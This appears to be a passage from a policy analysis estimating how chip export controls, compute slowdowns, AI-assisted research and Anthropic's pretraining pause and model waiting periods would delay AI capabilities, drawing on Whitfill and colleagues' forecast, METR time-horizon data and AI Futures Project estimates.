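Export controls might also bring the leader's date forward slightly, because chips that China can't buy go to someone else. If Nvidia had sold its other customers all the chips that used to go to China, which brought in 20% to 25% of its revenue, those customers' compute would have risen by 25% to 33%. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year from 2020 to 2025, so that increase equals five or six weeks of growth. The true effect is probably smaller, since without Chinese buyers Nvidia might have ordered fewer chips from its suppliers.

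The lag matters because it limits how long the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### A one-off cut and slower growth

Suppose a rival loses nine-tenths of its chips, and its compute then grows as fast as before. The threshold formula gives the delay:

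delay in years = log(size of the cut) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A given cut in compute delays easy and hard capabilities by the same amount of time, because the distance to the goal cancels out of the calculation. If algorithms keep improving regardless of hardware, effective compute grows 10.7x a year and a tenfold cut causes a delay of 1.0 year. If only hardware counts, effective compute grows 3.6x a year and the delay is 1.8 years.

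The table repeats the calculation with newer growth rates. Its last column applies the formula in reverse to convert the seven-month lag between American and Chinese models into a gap in effective compute.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Delay from a tenfold cut, if algorithms still gain 3x a year | Delay if only hardware counts | Gap behind a seven-month lag, if algorithms still gain 3x a year |
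|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x (2020 to 2025) | 12 months | 22 months | 4x |
| 5x (largest training runs since 2020) | 10 months | 17 months | 5x |
| 2.5x (AI chip sales since 2024) | 14 months | 30 months | 3x |

A fourfold or fivefold gap is much smaller than the roughly 15-fold gap in training compute between GPT-5 and the best Chinese models of 2025. More efficient methods, distillation of American models and errors in the compute estimates must account for the remaining factor of three or four.

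A lasting fall in the growth rate causes a longer delay the further away the goal is. In the next table, physical compute grows 1.9x a year instead of 3.6x, so it takes twice as long to double.

| Effective compute still needed | One-off tenfold cut | Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their pace | Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 1.0 year | 0.7 years | 1.9 years |
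| 10,000x | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000,000x | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 5.8 years |

The 2022 export ban immediately cut China off from the best chips, and limits on chipmaking tools slow the growth of its own chip output. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, the gap would widen 2.5-fold between 2025 and 2027 in McGuire's aggressive case. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, that would add about four and a half months to their lag.

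The two right-hand columns of the second table differ by a factor of almost three entirely because one assumes that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows, and the other does not.

### A forecast in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms do slow down. They start from two observations about 2019 to 2025: time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI spent on research and training also grew at a steady rate. They reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Their model has two equations:

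time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

yearly gain in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is the compute used for experiments. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation is a standard economic model of research, in which *λ* measures how much extra experiments help and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at the point where *A*^*β* grows exactly as fast as *E*^*λ*. From then on, algorithms grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute, with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and his co-authors also assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, which gives:

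growth in time horizon = *s* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth in compute

The slope *s* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Since time horizons and compute both grew steadily, *s* must have been constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

In the model, algorithmic progress comes only from experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. They chose it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, using an estimate that labour has about twice the weight of compute in OpenAI's research and a finding that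 OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption also determines which column of the first table applies. A rival that permanently loses nine-tenths of its compute keeps its existing algorithms, so at first it is about a year behind. But its experiments also shrink, so its algorithms gradually fall behind too. Its lag eventually reaches 1.8 years, the time it takes compute growing 3.6x a year to increase tenfold. This equals the hardware-only figure. It holds only if the rival learns nothing from other developers' experiments, which is not true of Chinese companies.

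### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *s* is constant, log time horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. For most of the models, they inferred time horizons from scores on other tests. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

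With a single slope fitted to 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test, compute explained 91% of the remaining variation. The trend flattened at the highest compute levels, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest. Counting only the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss raised the share explained to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

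The test supports the first equation but not the second. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it can't show what produces better algorithms, which the forecast depends on. It also covers only two model families, and a curve that flattens slightly fits the data better than a straight line. If the true relation is curved, the delays get longer, because each further gain in time horizon takes more compute than the last. With the curve, a slowdown postpones one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

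As a by-product, the model estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. This is close to the 2024 estimate based on language model loss, though the model's estimate includes training after pretraining and is based on success at practical tasks.

### Delays under OpenAI's own spending plans

Whitfill and his co-authors estimated future compute from OpenAI's internal projections of its spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–30 rate after 2030 and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate.

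If the old trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2029, compared with 2033 under the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay reaching month-long tasks by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of the growth needed to reach a month falls in the slow years after 2028.

The researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative. In it, the leader is constrained by a shortage of money rather than a ban. A rival facing a ban would start from a lower level of compute and might also grow more slowly, so its delay would combine the effects of both.

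### Time horizons measured in 2026

Growth has been faster than this forecast allowed for. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the change in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was measured at about 12 hours. At the old doubling time of seven months, the increase from five to 12 hours would have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 came roughly six months early.

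In April the AI Futures Project put the doubling time for AI time horizons at four to four and a half months instead of seven (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach one month (167 working hours) between May and July 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins, so the forecast's four-year delay would disappear for this milestone. Delays for longer tasks and higher reliability would shrink but remain.

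Time horizons are growing roughly twice as fast as before without a matching rise in the growth of compute, which doesn't fit well with a model that ties the two together. The rapid early expansion of reinforcement learning may explain the difference, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth once that expansion ends. If that is right, the faster growth is a temporary departure from the link between horizons and compute.

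Time-horizon measurements are uncertain. In January METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of four hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also enlarged its test in January from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of those 31.

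These errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months, which is small compared with the forecast's delays of four and seven years.

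By the middle of the year METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but judged the results consistent with the existing trend (METR, 2026). In November METR was finding it harder to measure how good models are at AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

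A more basic objection is that tests overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months, and more if horizons on real work grow more slowly, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI between June and October.

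If he is right, dates based on METR's trend are too early for research on the job. More of the remaining progress would fall in the years when compute growth is expected to slow, and the delays would be closer to the original forecast.

### AI researchers as a substitute for chips

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the work of human researchers, which would weaken the link between chips and algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill also co-wrote, sets out when that could happen. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff, if:

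*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing algorithms are 1% better, excluding help from AI models. Studies of AI and older industries put it below one, because ideas get harder to find. The help from AI depends on *c*, the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms, and *b*, the percentage gain in research output from 1% more capability.

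The paper turns the condition into a threshold that companies could measure. A one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports, published in September 2026, puts the gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared and finds that it has been rising.

All three terms can also change as research runs into a bottleneck. Whitfill's appendix assumes that labour and experimental compute can partly replace each other, with research effort proportional to *E*^0.33 × *L*^0.67, where *E* is experimental compute and *L* is labour. A developer that loses 90% of its experimental compute can make up for it with about three times as much labour. If instead every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, no amount of extra labour will make up for the loss.

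Even if research labour can substitute for compute, this is of limited help to a country short of chips, because AI researchers also run on chips and only human researchers are unaffected by a chip ban. If a tenfold cut in compute shrinks both the experiments and the number of AI researchers tenfold, research effort also falls tenfold and the substitution achieves nothing.

The strongest evidence that AI labour already matters comes from a METR report on Anthropic in early November 2026. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the same group's forecasting model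 had given that outcome a probability under 4%.

If compute keeps growing at the same rate, making overall progress 1.7x faster requires algorithmic progress to speed up by much more than 1.7x. Suppose effective compute used to grow 15x a year, with 5x from compute and 3x from algorithms. At 1.7 times that pace, it grows 100x a year. If compute still grows 5x, algorithms must improve 20x a year instead of 3x.

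The effect on a rival depends on whether it shares the speed-up. If it does, and effective compute grows 100x a year, a tenfold shortage sets it back only six months. If only the leader has the speed-up, a seven-month lag grows to 15 months within a year. Chip controls would matter more in that case, provided the speed-up depends on having many chips to run AI researchers on, but less if the rival could copy the results. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for a model that automates AI research, and maybe the model itself.

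One experiment gives some direct evidence that AI's help with research is growing. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot, and it compared the two models with each other, not with unaided work. This kind of research is also the least likely to run short of compute, because a researcher can test each change quickly.

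Evidence from harder research gives less support for full substitution. In its June evaluation, METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most.

None of these findings shows what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Tom Davidson considers this the question that matters for runaway progress. After the METR report he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would accelerate with compute held fixed (Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*). Gundlach's finding that most past gains needed larger training runs is a reason to doubt that it would, while Barnett's finding that many inventions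 took few chips is a reason to think it could. An export ban would slow a rival most if Whitfill's model is right and least if AI labour can replace experiments.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

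The figure is so small because almost everything else continues. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the postponed run will use better methods than it would have used in November. Developers can also keep improving their existing models with reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn that unused algorithmic progress builds up during any limit on pretraining, so a company could catch up quickly once the limit ended.

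Delaying the use of finished AI models has more effect in the same forecasting model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The table gives results from Lifland and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same forecasting model. ASI means artificial superintelligence.

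| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Unlike Anthropic's one-time postponement, the waits apply to every new model, so their effect adds up. The delays are still short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimated delays also depend on the forecasting model correctly describing the feedback loop between AI and AI research, and three months earlier that model had badly underestimated the current speed-up.

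We can infer little about export controls from the two-to-three-day figure. Anthropic kept all its chips and could use them for experiments, whereas a company that can't buy chips has fewer for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Anthropic's situation is more like that of a company under a rule that restricts only the largest clusters. Under the November 2026 limit on rented computers, for example, a Chinese company could still run many small experiments in separate data centres. If Larsen and colleagues are right about later training, a rule that blocked only large pretraining runs would delay such a company much less than one might expect from its loss of a big cluster.

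Lifland supports the waiting periods but considers them far too short. He thinks that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Controls that lengthened the lead from seven months to a year and a half would not change that conclusion.

### How soon each control takes effect

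A ban on chip exports stops deliveries at once, but its effect on AI models takes longer to appear. A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The ban therefore starts to affect models after roughly one to two years, or sooner if the company wanted the chips to run existing models.

Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to have an effect. A factory denied the best machines can keep using the ones it has, so it falls behind only when competitors move to better chips. SMIC lost access to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019, and this was clearly holding it back by around 2023. New limits on tools would probably take three to five years to reduce Chinese chip output noticeably, and another one or two to affect AI models.

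| Control | Approximate time until it affects AI models |
|---|---|
| Limits on renting overseas computers | Months, because the chips are already installed |
| Bans on AI chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Bans on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software | Between chips and tools |
| Bans on chipmaking tools | About 5 years |

Stockpiles lengthen these times, as Huawei's store of TSMC dies did for earlier controls on both tools and chips.

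The value of each control depends on when advanced AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. A chip ban introduced in December 2026 would begin to affect models between late 2027 and late 2028, which is late in that range or after it. A ban on tools would begin to affect them around 2031. On this forecast, only limits on computers that Chinese companies already rent are likely to take effect in time. Bans on chips and tools could still affect how many AI researchers China could run afterwards.

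The order reverses if compute growth slows and Whitfill's model is right. AI would then reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, about two years after a tool ban introduced now started working. Slower growth also makes each shortage last longer. If the growth of effective compute halved on a logarithmic scale, from 10.7x to 3.3x a year, a tenfold shortage would take 1.9 years to make up instead of 1.0.

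Forecast dates have also been changing faster than the slower controls can take effect. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and all his colleagues thought it likely in 2027. A government that restricts chipmaking tools must act about five years before the restrictions affect any model, using forecasts that can change by a year or more in a quarter.
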